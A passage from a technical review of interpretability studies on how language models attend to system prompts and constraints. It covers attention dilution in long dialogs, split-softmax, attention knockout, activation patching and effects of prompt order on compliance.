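The best-known argument linking weaker compliance to falling attention concerns long conversations. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied system prompts, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. They wrote 100 of them, such as "Always reply in French", each with a short program that scores compliance from 0 to 1. Two copies of a chatbot with different system prompts talked to each other for eight rounds. To test compliance at a given round, the researchers replaced the last message to one chatbot with a probe question and scored its reply.

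In 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its system prompt less and less and gradually adopted the instructions of the chatbot it was talking to. GPT-3.5's adherence to its system prompt fell less, by about 10%.

To look for a cause, Li and colleagues plotted the attention mass on the system prompt in 12 conversations. The mass stayed roughly level while the model wrote each reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. They argue that this rules out the simplest form of dilution. If attention were spread evenly over all earlier tokens, the mass would decline smoothly as the text grew, regardless of who was writing.

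The argument counts against even spreading but not against dilution in general, because tokens can have very different unnormalised weights. Suppose the system prompt and the rest of the text each have a total unnormalised weight of 100, so the system prompt's attention mass is 0.50. A reply of 50 tokens with a weight of 0.1 each lowers that mass only to 0.49. A user message of 50 tokens with a weight of 2 each then lowers it to 0.33, and another reply like the first leaves it at 0.32. This produces the same plateaus and drops, although the system prompt's scores never change.

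Recording the scores before the softmax would help settle this. If the system prompt's scores hold steady while the total for other tokens grows, the drop in attention is dilution. If the system prompt's scores fall, the match has weakened, perhaps because of distance or because the later text produces different queries. In Li and colleagues' geometric explanation of the steps, the model's own words stay within the range of directions covered by the system prompt's vectors, while the user's words widen that range. The explanation depends on a simplified model without feed-forward layers, and it doesn't distinguish dilution from a weaker match.

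The drop in attention could cause the drift even if it is only dilution, but the evidence for this is limited. The published plot shows one head of LLaMA2-7B, while the drift measurements come from the 70B chat model and GPT-3.5. Li and colleagues describe the result as a co-occurrence. The model may also drift because it imitates the examples of other behaviour that accumulate in the conversation, however much attention it gives the system prompt. That explanation fits well with the model's gradual adoption of the other chatbot's instructions.

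### Split-softmax

Li and colleagues tested their hypothesis by increasing attention to the system prompt. If its tokens have a total mass of π in some head, their method, split-softmax, raises the total to πᵏ, with *k* between 0 and 1:

$$a'_j = \begin{cases} a_j \,\dfrac{\pi^k}{\pi} & \text{for tokens in the system prompt} \\[2ex] a_j \,\dfrac{1-\pi^k}{1-\pi} & \text{for all other tokens} \end{cases}$$

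With *k* = 0.5, a mass of 0.09 becomes 0.30, and every other token keeps 77% of its weight. A mass of 0.36 becomes 0.60, so the smallest masses grow by the largest factor. The weights still sum to 1, and their proportions within each group stay the same.

Strong interventions can damage a model's other abilities, so Li and colleagues compared split-softmax with other methods at equal drops in score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They ran 16-turn conversations with LLaMA2-70B-chat, using all 20 ordered pairs of five system prompts. One alternative repeated the system prompt before user messages. Another, classifier-free guidance, ran the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerated the difference between the two predictions. Split-softmax generally achieved equal or better compliance for the same drop in MMLU score.

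The split-softmax results show that raising attention to an instruction can improve compliance, but they are weaker evidence that falling attention causes drift. Split-softmax did better than repetition early in the conversation but worse later. If lost attention were the main problem, one might expect split-softmax to help most in the later rounds, where the system prompt's attention mass is smallest and the method increases it by the largest factor. The comparison isn't decisive, though, because repetition puts a fresh copy of the prompt close to the reply.

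A more direct test would restore the system prompt's attention mass in later rounds to its first-round level. If attention is responsible, compliance should decline less. A second test would replace the conversation with neutral text of the same length. If attention falls by the same amount but the model keeps replying in French, the content of the conversation is the more likely cause of the decline.

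### Measuring the effect of each slot

An analyst can adapt Hsieh and colleagues' subtraction to constraints by rewording A, B and C so that they have the same number of tokens. The analyst also chooses the heads in advance, leaves out the first token, and measures attention from the same reference answer each time.

The next step is to put neutral text of equal length, such as "The shop is on a quiet street", in each slot in turn and record its attention mass. Several neutral sentences are better than one, because every sentence has some content. The analyst then runs all six orders of the three constraints, so that each constraint appears twice in each slot, and averages over many tasks. The last step is to subtract the average of the three constraints in each slot from each constraint's mass in that slot.

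The results might look like this, with the difference from the slot average in brackets:

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (French) | 0.14 (+0.02) | 0.08 (+0.02) | 0.11 (0.00) |
| B (no commas) | 0.10 (−0.02) | 0.04 (−0.02) | 0.07 (−0.04) |
| C (closing phrase) | 0.12 (0.00) | 0.06 (0.00) | 0.15 (+0.04) |
| Slot average | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Neutral text | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

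Attention to the French constraint falls by 0.06 between slots 1 and 2, but so does attention to everything else, including the neutral text. The constraint stays 0.02 above the slot average, so the drop isn't evidence of anything specific to it.

In slot 3, however, C rises to 0.04 above the slot average, while A and B each appear to lose 0.02. These losses are an artefact of subtracting the slot average, which rises because C receives extra attention there. Measured against the neutral text, A is 0.07 higher and B 0.03 higher in every slot, while C is 0.05 higher in the first two slots and 0.11 higher in the third. Resampling whole tasks, as in the compliance experiments, would show whether a difference of this size exceeds the noise.

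The slot averages are still worth keeping. If the model breaks constraints more often in slot 2 because everything there receives little attention, then position bias explains the order effect, and subtracting it would remove what the researcher was looking for. The subtraction shows which differences are specific to a constraint. Testing whether the differences shared across constraints affect compliance requires an intervention that gives the text in slot 2 the attention it would have received in slot 1.

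## Comparing attention in obeyed and broken instructions

Once a researcher has measured attention to the French constraint and adjusted for the constraint's position in the prompt, they can compare answers that obey it with answers that break it. Two studies made this kind of comparison. In one, models attended less to the constraints when they failed, and in the other they attended more. Neither study compared attention across different orders of the same constraints, but both are relevant to the claim that attention weights predict compliance. The likely reasons for their disagreement would complicate a study of order just as much.

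### Less attention when reasoning hurts compliance

*When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow instructions better if they first reason step by step. It used IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with one to three checkable constraints each, and ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 instructions whose constraints often depend on one another. Reasoning lowered compliance in 13 of 14 models on IFEval and in every model on ComplexBench. Llama-3-8B's score fell the most on IFEval, from 75.2% to 59.0%, but it lost only 0.9 points on ComplexBench. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 0.4 points on IFEval.

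To look for a cause, they had GPT-4o mark the words of each constraint in the prompt. They then ran each prompt with and without reasoning, and measured attention to the marked words while the model wrote its answer, leaving out the reasoning itself. For each layer, the score is

$$\beta = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t \in A}\ \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C} a_{tj}$$

where *A* is the set of answer positions, *C* is the set of constraint tokens and *a* is the attention weight averaged over all heads. This is the mean weight per token, with no correction for the length of the context. They subtracted the score with reasoning from the score without it, and the result was positive for most prompts. The drop was larger on average where reasoning had made compliance worse than where it had improved it, especially in the early and middle layers. Li and colleagues conclude that lower attention to constraints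 predicts the failures that reasoning causes.

This comparison covered only Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, which satisfied 36% and 49% of IFEval's constraints even without reasoning. It therefore gives no direct evidence about the 16-point fall in Llama-3-8B.

A large drop can also come from a high starting point. Suppose the score falls from 0.004 to 0.002 on a prompt where reasoning broke a constraint, and from 0.003 to 0.002 on a prompt where reasoning fixed one. The first drop is twice as large, but the answers written after reasoning have the same score, even though one failed and the other succeeded. The model handled prompts in the first group well without reasoning, so their scores may well start higher. Li and colleagues describe lower attention during the failed answers, and often a bump in attention during the improved ones, but this is a general impression from reviewing hundreds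 of plots.

Reasoning also gives the model a second place to find the constraint. In one of their examples, the prompt asked for a cover letter that ends with an exact phrase. The model repeated the phrase in its reasoning, wrote a note not to add a signature, and then complied. Its answer could draw on that reasoning, but the score counts only attention to the original words in the prompt. Lower attention to those words may just mean that the model was using the copy in its reasoning.

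The scoring is also a problem. Li and colleagues say they assessed the model's answer, but in another of their examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote an Italian haiku without commas and still failed the comma rule because its reasoning before the haiku contained commas. If this happened often, the checker caused part of the fall in compliance, and some answers counted as failures in the attention comparison had followed the instruction.

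Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, removed the reasoning before scoring and found much smaller effects. Turning on the built-in thinking mode lowered the share of fully compliant IFEval answers by 0.6 to 3.5 points in five Qwen3 models. Among four Hunyuan models, three improved and one stayed the same. The models and their way of reasoning also differ, so the scoring may not explain the smaller effects.

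Although the average changes are small, between 10% and 20% of prompts switched between pass and fail in the Qwen3 models, in both directions. Thinking helped with constraints that require counting or planning, such as a minimum number of words, and hurt with constraints on exact form. The second group includes the three constraints in the bicycle prompt (response language, a ban on commas and a required closing phrase). Compliance with exact-form constraints fell by 8.5 points, but by only about 2 points among pairs of answers with similar lengths. Length therefore seems to matter a lot, although matching by length also removes the prompts where thinking changed the answer most.

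### More attention when the task goes wrong

*On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, by Qi, Peng and colleagues, starts from tasks that a model has already solved. They extracted five constraints from each successful solution, covering its method, length, style, keywords and structure, and added them to the original task. The model should be able to meet these constraints, since it had already done so without being asked. They then measured how many of the tasks it still solved.

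Every model lost some accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 97% of the maths problems, 93% of the coding tasks and 85% of the questions that require combining several facts. In one failure, it had to work out how many crabs three people own in total and answer in at least 18 full sentences. It correctly worked out that they had 40, 36 and 46, but added these up to 86 instead of 122.

The constraints cause only part of this loss. As a control, Qi and colleagues lengthened the maths problems to match the versions with constraints, without adding any requirements. The resulting drop, which they call negligible, averaged 5.4 points across the six models tested, compared with 10.6 points when they added constraints. Because the experiment includes only problems that the model solved the first time, almost any change to the prompt will make it fail a few that it had barely solved.

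Moving the constraints in front of the task lowered the success rate of Qwen2.5-7B from 86.5% to 80.5% but raised that of OpenReasoning-Nemotron-14B from 91.1% to 94.6%. The other four models changed by 2 points or less. Prompt layout can therefore affect whether a model solves the task as well as whether it complies, and the direction of the effect can differ between models.

For the attention analysis, they compared successful and failed maths runs in seven models. At each step of the answer, they took the smallest set of tokens that together hold half of a head's attention. The score is

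$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{constraint tokens as a share of this set}}{\text{constraint tokens as a share of the whole context}}$$

averaged over the heads in the last four layers. A score of 1 means that constraint tokens are as common among the most-attended tokens as in the text as a whole. Failed runs scored higher at most steps. Both groups rose as the answer went on, but the failures rose much more sharply towards the end. Qi and colleagues suggest that excessive attention to the constraints interferes with the model's reasoning.

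### Can both results be right?

The two studies count different things as failures. In Li and colleagues' study a failed run breaks a constraint, while in Qi and colleagues' study it gets the wrong answer. A run can do one without the other. When Qi and colleagues required up to 16 keywords in a maths solution, models satisfied over 94% of the keyword constraints but solved only 84% of the problems. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) similarly reports that the quality of responses collapsed when they obeyed simple bans, such as a ban on commas. Both findings could be correct if strong attention to constraints helps a model obey them but distracts it from the arithmetic. Sorting the maths runs by both outcomes would test this. If this explanation is right, then among runs with the wrong answer, those that obeyed the constraints should have higher attention scores.

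The scores also respond to length in opposite ways. Dilution lowers Li and colleagues' score as the context grows, an effect that *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) derives for reasoning tokens. Qi and colleagues divide by the constraint's share of the context, which shrinks as the answer grows, so their score can rise. The following example assumes that one head spreads its attention evenly within the most-attended set and evenly over the remaining tokens:

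| | Short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the context | 400 | 2,000 |
| Constraint tokens | 100 (25%) | 100 (5%) |
| Tokens holding half the attention | 20 | 50 |
| Constraint tokens among these | 2 (10%) | 5 (10%) |
| Qi and colleagues' score | 0.10/0.25 = 0.4 | 0.10/0.05 = 2.0 |
| Mean weight per constraint token | 0.0018 | 0.0007 |

Constraint tokens make up a tenth of the most-attended tokens in both runs, yet attention to the constraint rises fivefold on one score and falls by more than half on the other. If failed runs are longer than successful ones in both studies, the two results could appear without any difference in how the model treats constraints.

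It is unclear whether failed runs are longer than successful ones. Li and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between reasoning length and compliance. This counts against length as the explanation for their result, and against the idea that dilution itself breaks constraints, since longer reasoning should then reduce compliance more. Qi and colleagues don't report the lengths of successful and failed runs. Their failed runs may be longer, because hard problems often need longer solutions and a model that has gone wrong may keep writing.

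They also do not explain how they aligned steps from runs of different lengths, which matters because the gap is widest late in the answer. If step 1,000 means the thousandth token, only long runs contribute to it, and those may be the runs on the hardest problems. If they instead rescaled every run from 0% to 100%, the 90% mark comes after much more text in a long run than in a short one, so the constraints make up a smaller share of the context, which pushes the score up. Either method could widen the gap near the end.

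A model may also attend more to the constraints because it is already failing, for example after making a mistake or when it can't reconcile its solution with a required method. Senthil Kumar found a similar pattern in the Qwen3 models' written reasoning. A program scored each passage of the reasoning for relevance to a constraint and kept the highest score. For constraints that require counting or planning, this score averaged 2.82 where thinking had turned a pass into a fail, compared with 0.99 where the model passed both with and without thinking. The first group has only 39 cases, and relevance in the text isn't a measure of attention. But the outcome here was compliance, so the difference between compliance and task success can't fully explain why failures sometimes coincide with more focus on the constraints.

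Knowing when the error occurred would help decide between these accounts. Higher attention to the constraints could have contributed to the first mistake only if it began before that mistake. The late gap in the averages does not settle this, because mistakes can also come late, as when Claude got the sum about the crabs wrong only at the final addition.

Failures may also be too varied to treat as one group. When one constraint in Vasileva's tests banned a particular letter, about 90% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's failures were ordinary violations, while about 90% of GPT-5.2's were refusals that used the letter in explaining that the request was not feasible. A model that is explaining a rule probably attends to it heavily, so the average attention to the rule across failures could depend on how many of them are refusals. The failed maths runs also include both wrong reasoning and correct solutions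 in the wrong format.

### Prediction without causation

Even a difference that survives these checks would show only that attention predicts failure. *Attention Satisfies* (Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential example, studied factual questions, such as the year a particular basketball player was born. It treated the player's name as a constraint that the answer must satisfy, which is a looser use of "constraint" than a checkable requirement like "use no commas".

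One study used over 40,000 prompts and Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. It recorded how much attention the last token of the prompt paid to the constraint in every head, keeping the largest weight when the constraint had several tokens. A logistic regression used these weights to predict whether the answer would be correct. It did about as well as the probability the model gave to its answer, and combining the two usually worked best. Unlike that probability, the attention weights could also show which of two constraints the model was likely to miss.

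However, attention also tracked how well known the player was. The models were more accurate about popular players, and popularity predicted from attention had a rank correlation of at least 0.65 with actual popularity. A model might attend strongly to a familiar name because earlier layers have already recognised it, and answer correctly because it has learned the fact. In that case, forcing more attention onto an obscure name would not help. The regression outperformed popularity as a predictor, so attention added some information, but popularity is only a rough measure of which facts a model has learned. Yuksekgonul and colleagues left interventions on attention to future work.

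In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) predicted models' behavior from their attention and then intervened. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. In the training data, valid strings were properly nested, like "(())", and invalid ones had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A model could therefore classify every training string correctly either by checking the nesting or by counting brackets. Strings like "))((" show which rule a model has learned, because they have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not properly nested.

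In some models, a head's attention from the final token distinguished brackets that break the nesting from those that don't. The researchers identified these heads using only ordinary strings, but the models that had them usually applied the nesting rule to the new strings too. On held-out models, this prediction had an AUROC of 0.85, which means that a randomly chosen nesting model had an 85% chance of ranking above a randomly chosen model of another kind. Guessing would give 0.5.

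They then replaced the attention weights with uniform ones. This weakened the nesting rule for one type of head, as expected, but strengthened it for the more common type. Heads of the more common type were a good sign that a model had learned to check nesting, but they interfered with the checking.

In a second task, 79 models turned English statements into questions. A head that attended to the main auxiliary verb, such as "does", predicted which grammatical rule a model would apply to new sentences, with an AUROC of 0.76. Ablating these heads changed the average result by less than one percentage point. The attention pattern therefore predicted the models' behaviour but was not necessary for it, although other parts of the network may have compensated for its loss. For this reason, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues regard a null result from ablation as weak evidence.

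These models were tiny, and the predictions compared different models rather than different prompts. Still, the results show that a pattern can reliably indicate a behaviour even when it hinders that behaviour or has no measurable effect on it. Similarly, attention to the French constraint might rise whenever the model has encoded the request, whether or not the answer depends on those attention weights.

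The experiment also shows why attention should be compared with a baseline. A model's depth, width and weight decay (a training setting) predicted its rule better than attention did, with an AUROC of 0.95. But when the test models used a combination of depth and weight decay that was absent from the data used to fit the predictor, these settings did barely better than chance, at 0.54, while attention still reached 0.73. The equivalent for constraint order would be to test the predictor on tasks or constraint types that were not in the data used to fit it.

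### A better comparison

A comparison of successes and failures should start with prompts of similar difficulty. A researcher can measure how often the model obeys the French constraint when it is the only constraint in the prompt, then compare attention among tasks with similar rates. Using the same items under both conditions is better still. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) compared reasoning with direct answers on the same items. Both methods did worse on the items that led to long reasoning, which suggests that those items were harder, but the loss from reasoning relative to direct answers also grew as the reasoning got longer.

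Running one prompt many times controls completely for difficulty, but it works only for some constraints. All runs have identical attention weights until the model generates its first word. If that word determines whether the answer is in French, only chance separates the successes from the failures, and the researcher has to compare different prompts instead. With a rule against commas, the runs diverge long before most violations, so attention could differ between them in the steps before the first comma.

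Researchers should control for length by comparing answers after the same number of generated tokens and stopping at the first violation. Stopping there also keeps the model's reaction to a mistake out of the score. If the model reasons before answering, they should count its restatements of the constraint separately. They should also report attention both as a raw weight and relative to neutral text in the same prompt. If the result reverses between these two measures, it probably reflects a difference in length.

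Researchers must also check how often a supposed sign of failure appears in successes. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, found one attention signature in 90% of failures to avoid a forbidden word, but also in 93% of successes. If 300 of 1,000 answers failed, the signature would appear in 270 failures and 651 successes, so an answer that shows it would have a 29% chance of failing, slightly below the overall rate of 30%. A signature found in 60% of failures and 20% of successes would be much more informative, because 56% of the answers that show it would fail.

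The final step is to predict compliance on new tasks, first from the constraint's type, slot, length and difficulty, and then from the same information plus attention. If attention doesn't improve the predictions, the difference between successes and failures probably came from those other factors. The model's probability of a compliant opening, such as a French first word, is a useful second baseline but is harder to interpret. That probability depends on the attention weights, so they could cause a failure and still add nothing to the prediction once the probability is known.

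Researchers can also use a predictor of this kind to test how much of the order effect attention predicts. In the earlier example, compliance was 90% under A-B-C and 70% under C-B-A. The researcher fits a predictor to attention and compliance under A-B-C, leaving out the slot, and then applies it to the attention scores from C-B-A. If it predicts 88% compliance there, the change in attention predicts only 2 points of the 20-point drop. If it predicts 72%, the change predicts 18 points, which is enough to justify an experiment that alters the attention weights.

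## Blocking attention to test what a layout effect depends on

To find out whether the answer depends on information from the French constraint's tokens, a researcher has to intervene in the model's computation, even if attention to the constraint predicts most of the drop in compliance between A-B-C and C-B-A. One method, attention knockout, blocks the transfer of information between chosen tokens. Another, activation patching, copies internal vectors from one run of the model into another.

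### Attention knockout

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, introduced attention knockout to find out how a model retrieves a fact. The method works in the same way as the causal mask. To stop position *i* from drawing on position *j*, the researcher overwrites the attention score before the softmax:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = -\infty \quad \text{in every head of the chosen layers}$$

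The weight on *j* becomes exactly zero, and the remaining tokens share the weight it had. In the earlier three-token example, blocking "French" raises the weight on "no" from 0.24 to 0.73 and the weight on "commas" from 0.09 to 0.27. A knockout therefore removes one source and amplifies the others, and either change could affect the output. Blocking some other tokens as a control helps show which change is responsible.

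Geva and colleagues tested GPT-2 and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by". They stopped the last position, where the model predicts the next word, from attending either to the subject ("Beats Music") or to the rest of the prompt. They blocked attention in neighbouring layers, 9 of 48 at a time in GPT-2 and 5 of 28 in GPT-J.

Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words cut it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The model used the other words first and then the subject, even when the prompt gave them in a different order.

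A drop like this shows that the prediction depends on what the blocked path carries in those layers, but it doesn't explain why compliance differs between layouts. In the earlier example, compliance was 90% in A-B-C and 70% in C-B-A. If blocking the answer's attention to the French constraint lowers both figures to 5%, the model needs that path in both orders, but the gap is still unexplained. Blocking a path that accounts for the gap would lower compliance in A-B-C to 70% and leave C-B-A unchanged.

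### Activation patching

In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on a source prompt and saves its internal vectors. The researcher then runs the model on a target prompt, replaces the vector at a chosen token and layer with the one from the source run, and lets the computation continue. If the answer changes, the copied vector must contain enough information to change it.

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applied this to Qwen3-VL-8B, which takes both images and text. Each image was a strip of panels containing a shape and a letter, and a typical question was "What is the letter inside the star?" The source and target runs used different images and questions, designed so that each kind of copied information would produce a different letter.

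They copied the vector at the colon after "Answer" from the source to the target, one layer at a time. Up to layer 20 of 36, the target kept its own answer in at least 99.6% of cases. Between layers 23 and 29, the target tended to name the letter that its own image showed at the location the source had been asked about. From layer 30, it gave the source's letter in at least 95% of cases. The vector therefore held a location first and a letter later, which a knockout alone could not have shown.

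For constraint order, a researcher could copy the vectors at "Write in French" from A-B-C into C-B-A. If compliance rose from 70% to 78%, those vectors would account for 8 points of the 20-point difference. If compliance didn't change, the result would be harder to interpret, because the relevant information might be at other tokens or the copied vectors might not work properly in their new context.

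### Blocking one path or every route

When one attention path is blocked, information may still arrive by another. In the shape task, the model produces its answer at the colon, but the question names the shape a few tokens earlier. When Gandikota and colleagues blocked the colon from attending to the shape word, the model still answered correctly in 99.7% of cases. When they instead blocked the tokens in between from attending to the shape word, accuracy was 90.6%. Blocking both routes reduced it to 25.3%, about what guessing among four panels would give. Blocking access to the token just before the shape word had almost no effect.

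Blocking only the direct path would have made the shape word seem almost unimportant. *VLA-Trace* (2026), a study of models that control robots, therefore blocks some paths in every layer to test whether the model needs them at all. It also blocks windows of layers, because information can get around a single blocked layer.

The bicycle prompt has the same problem, and it affects the two orders differently. In A-B-C, the tokens of B and C come between the French constraint and the answer, and they can pass on its content. In C-B-A, the French constraint comes last, so few tokens separate it from the answer. Blocking the direct path from the answer to "French" might therefore have a smaller effect in A-B-C, even if the model relies on the constraint equally in both orders. To block every route, the researcher has to stop all later tokens from attending to the constraint in all layers. Comparing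 the effects of the direct block and the full block within each order shows how much the indirect routes can make up for the loss of the direct one.

### A passage before or after the question

The most thorough use of these methods on prompt layout is *Lost in the Prompt Order*, by Ok and Lee. They tested 21 decoder models, ranging from 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, on reading comprehension questions with four answer options. The models answered 69.3% of questions correctly when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.5% when it came after them. Every model did worse on average with the passage last.

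One of the three explanations Ok and Lee tested was that models have seen the passage-last layout less often in training. If instruction tuning were responsible, tuned models should have a larger gap between layouts than the base models they were built from. In nine matched pairs, the average gap was 14.1 points for the tuned models and 14.7 for the base models. Adding five solved examples in the passage-last layout raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. These results make instruction tuning an unlikely cause, but base models could have learned a preference for one layout from their original training text.

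The effect also doesn't seem to come from the models forgetting the options while reading the passage. When asked, they could still repeat the options 94.7% of the time with the passage last and 93.5% with the passage first. However, repeating an option is easier than weighing it against a passage.

Ok and Lee favour the causal mask as the explanation. When the options come before the passage, they can't draw on it, so the model has to compare the two at the very end. They report that accuracy with the passage last was about the same as with no passage. The passage did help Gemini 3 Flash in that position, though. The model scored 66.4% without a passage, 75.5% with the passage last and 87.4% with the passage first.

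The mask doesn't explain why the gap was 22.4 points when the correct answer was option A but only 9.9 points when it was D, since it hides a later passage from all four options equally. Ok and Lee note that D is closest to the passage, but a tendency to guess D when unsure would produce the same pattern.

### Models without a causal mask

If the mask causes the gap, models without one should not have it. The average gap was 14.7 points in the decoders, 2.3 in Flan-T5 models and about zero in encoder-only models such as BERT. Flan-T5 processes the prompt with an encoder, in which every token can attend to every other, and then generates the answer with a decoder.

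The result for encoder-only models is uninformative because they scored only 21% to 24% in either layout. Guessing would give 25%, so they had no above-chance accuracy that a worse layout could reduce. The largest Flan-T5 model and Dream, a language model in which tokens can draw on later ones within a block, are better evidence. The Flan-T5 model scored 77.4% with the passage first and 76.0% with it last. Dream's base version scored 77.6% and 78.0%, compared with 61.6% without the passage, so it made good use of the passage in both layouts.

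Ok and Lee also tested FalconMamba, which reads from left to right but has no attention mechanism. The base version scored 72.2% with the passage first and 54.0% with the passage last. A model can therefore show a large layout effect without attention. The effect seems to depend on the model processing earlier text before it has seen later text. But the models in this comparison also differ in their training, so changing the computation inside one model is a better test.

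### Recreating and repairing the gap

Ok and Lee tried to recreate the gap by blocking the options from attending to the passage in passage-first prompts. Accuracy fell 26.8 points, from 69.3% to 42.5%. They then tried to improve accuracy on passage-last prompts by replacing the options' vectors in the middle and later layers with vectors from a passage-first run of the same question. This raised accuracy by 6.0 points, while repeating the options after the passage raised it by 8.2 points.

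Averaging their results for individual models by family gives the following changes, in percentage points:

| Models | Moving the passage to the end | Blocking options from the passage | Patching the options | Repeating the options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (6 models) | −13.1 | −12.6 | −1.0 | +7.7 |
| Gemma 2 (4 models) | −14.4 | −11.5 | +7.5 | +11.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 and 3 (11 models) | −15.7 | −40.1 | +9.2 | +7.4 |
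| All 21 models | −14.7 | −26.8 | +6.0 | +8.2 |

Patching closes about 40% of the gap (6.0 of 14.7 points). The rest may depend on the question's vectors, on the layers that Ok and Lee left unpatched, or on something other than access to the passage. In the Llama models, patching didn't help on average, although repeating the options did. A useful control would copy in the options' vectors from a run with an unrelated passage. If accuracy still rose, the gain would not come from the passage's content.

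Blocking does almost twice as much damage as moving the passage, so it doesn't simply recreate the passage-last layout. With blocking, information from the passage can still reach the options through the question tokens between them, which can't happen when the passage comes last. If access to the passage were all that mattered, blocking should therefore do no more damage than moving the passage.

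The two losses are similar in the Llama and Gemma models, and the extra loss from blocking comes entirely from Qwen. On one set of science questions, Qwen2.5-3B scored 98% with the passage first, 93% with the passage last and 24.5%, about chance, with attention from the options to the passage blocked. The options can't attend to the passage when it comes last either, so losing that attention should not by itself reduce the score to chance. Blocking it probably disrupted something else.

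Attention sinks may be involved. Llama and Gemma models normally receive a special marker at the start of the text, and the options could still attend to it. Qwen models normally receive no such marker, so if the blocked span reached the first token, their options could attend to neither the sink nor the passage. Repeating the test with the first few tokens left visible would check this.

When the models were asked to reason step by step, accuracy fell from 69.3% to 58.1% with the passage first and from 54.5% to 50.6% with the passage last. The gap narrowed from 14.7 to 7.5 points because passage-first accuracy fell more. Ok and Lee also scored the reasoned answers differently, so the results with and without reasoning are not directly comparable. The evidence from Gemini 3 Flash is clearer, since reasoning raised its passage-last accuracy from 75.5% to 90.9% and the gap shrank from 11.8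 to 2.0 points.

### From answer options to parallel constraints

A model can't judge an answer option without the passage, but it can understand "use no commas" without having read "write in French". The bottleneck Ok and Lee describe therefore gives little reason to expect a large order effect in the bicycle prompt. It applies more naturally to a constraint that refers to something else, such as "use the same language for the title", or to one placed before the task it restricts.

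The mask also can't be used to predict which order will work better. Ok and Lee tested ten models on questions without answer options, measuring accuracy by word overlap with the correct answer. Accuracy was 61.2 with the question after the passage and 49.5 with the question before it, although putting the question first lets the passage's tokens draw on it, which one might expect to help. Reversing A-B-C to C-B-A likewise gives the constraints some new sources to draw on and removes others.

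A knockout can test whether information passing between constraints matters. In both orders, the researcher stops the tokens of each constraint, A, B and C, from attending to the other constraints. Those tokens can still attend to the task, and the answer can still attend to them. The researcher must also cut off any words or line breaks between the constraints, because they could relay information. If the gap in compliance between the two orders falls from 20 points to 5, most of it depended on information passing between constraints. If it stays at 20, the cause is more likely to be distance or the way the model reads the constraints while answering.

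### Heads that read one instruction

In a November 2026 study, Gandikota and colleagues also found a small set of heads that Qwen3-VL-8B uses to follow one instruction. When several panels contained the requested shape, the model listed their letters from left to right. Adding "List them from right to left" to the question reversed the order.

To find the heads responsible, the researchers blocked each of the model's 1,152 heads in turn from attending to this instruction. They also tested each head as the only one that could attend to it. They chose the size of the set on one group of images and tested it once on another. With one letter already written, they checked whether the next letter was the one that a left-to-right list would give:

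| Heads blocked from the instruction | Lists that continued left to right |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0% |
| All 1,152 | 100.0% |
| The 16 selected heads | 98.4% |
| All heads except those 16 | 0.0% |
| 16 random heads from the same layers | at most 1.6% |
| The 16 selected heads, blocked from other words in the question instead | 0.0% |

This is strong evidence that, for this task, the model depends on those 16 heads to read the instruction, and that they are enough on their own. The controls rule out the possibility that blocking any 16 heads, or blocking these heads' access to any part of the question, would have the same effect.

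The instruction was about the order of the answer, and it stood in the same place in every prompt, so the experiment doesn't address constraint order. A researcher could use the same search to do so, by finding the heads that read the French constraint in A-B-C and then blocking them in C-B-A. Comparing the heads' attention across the two orders makes sense if the same heads matter in both. If different heads read the constraint in C-B-A, a researcher who follows only the original set would mistake the change for a loss of attention.

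Other behaviours may not depend on so few heads. Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, studied a small encoder that chooses between options, each with a name and a description. The model computes each option's score from a marker token. When they attached the names to the wrong descriptions, a fine-tuned version of the model followed the misplaced name in 67% of 320 test questions. Blocking attention from the markers to the names in four of the 28 layers cut this to 16%, while accuracy with the original names stayed at 90%. No single head accounted for more than 9 percentage points of the drop.

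Khan and colleagues also compared attention mass with the effects of their interventions. The rank correlation was 0.73 across layers but only 0.01 across heads, so attention mass was a reasonable guide to which layers mattered but no guide to which heads did.

### When the model's own replies get in the way

Blocking can also test explanations for failures in longer conversations. In *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B maths problems either complete or in pieces over several turns. Accuracy fell from 90.2% with the complete problem to 65.9% with the pieces over several turns. It was 87.4% when the pieces came in the same order in a single message, so most of the loss came from the turns and the replies between them.

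The researchers compared the average attention to the user's evidence with attention to the model's own earlier guesses, but called this ratio descriptive rather than causal. They then masked the guesses. Masking shifted the model's preference towards the correct answer by 0.86 on a logarithmic scale in the 324 cases where the model had given its earlier wrong answer at least as much probability as the correct one. In the other 213 cases, the shift was only 0.005.

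Masking a wrong answer could help because the model can no longer copy it, which is close to the mechanism Lin and colleagues propose. Zeng and colleagues found their largest order effects when users added constraints over several turns. Masking the model's intermediate drafts in those conversations would test whether the drafts contributed to the effect.

### How these tests can mislead

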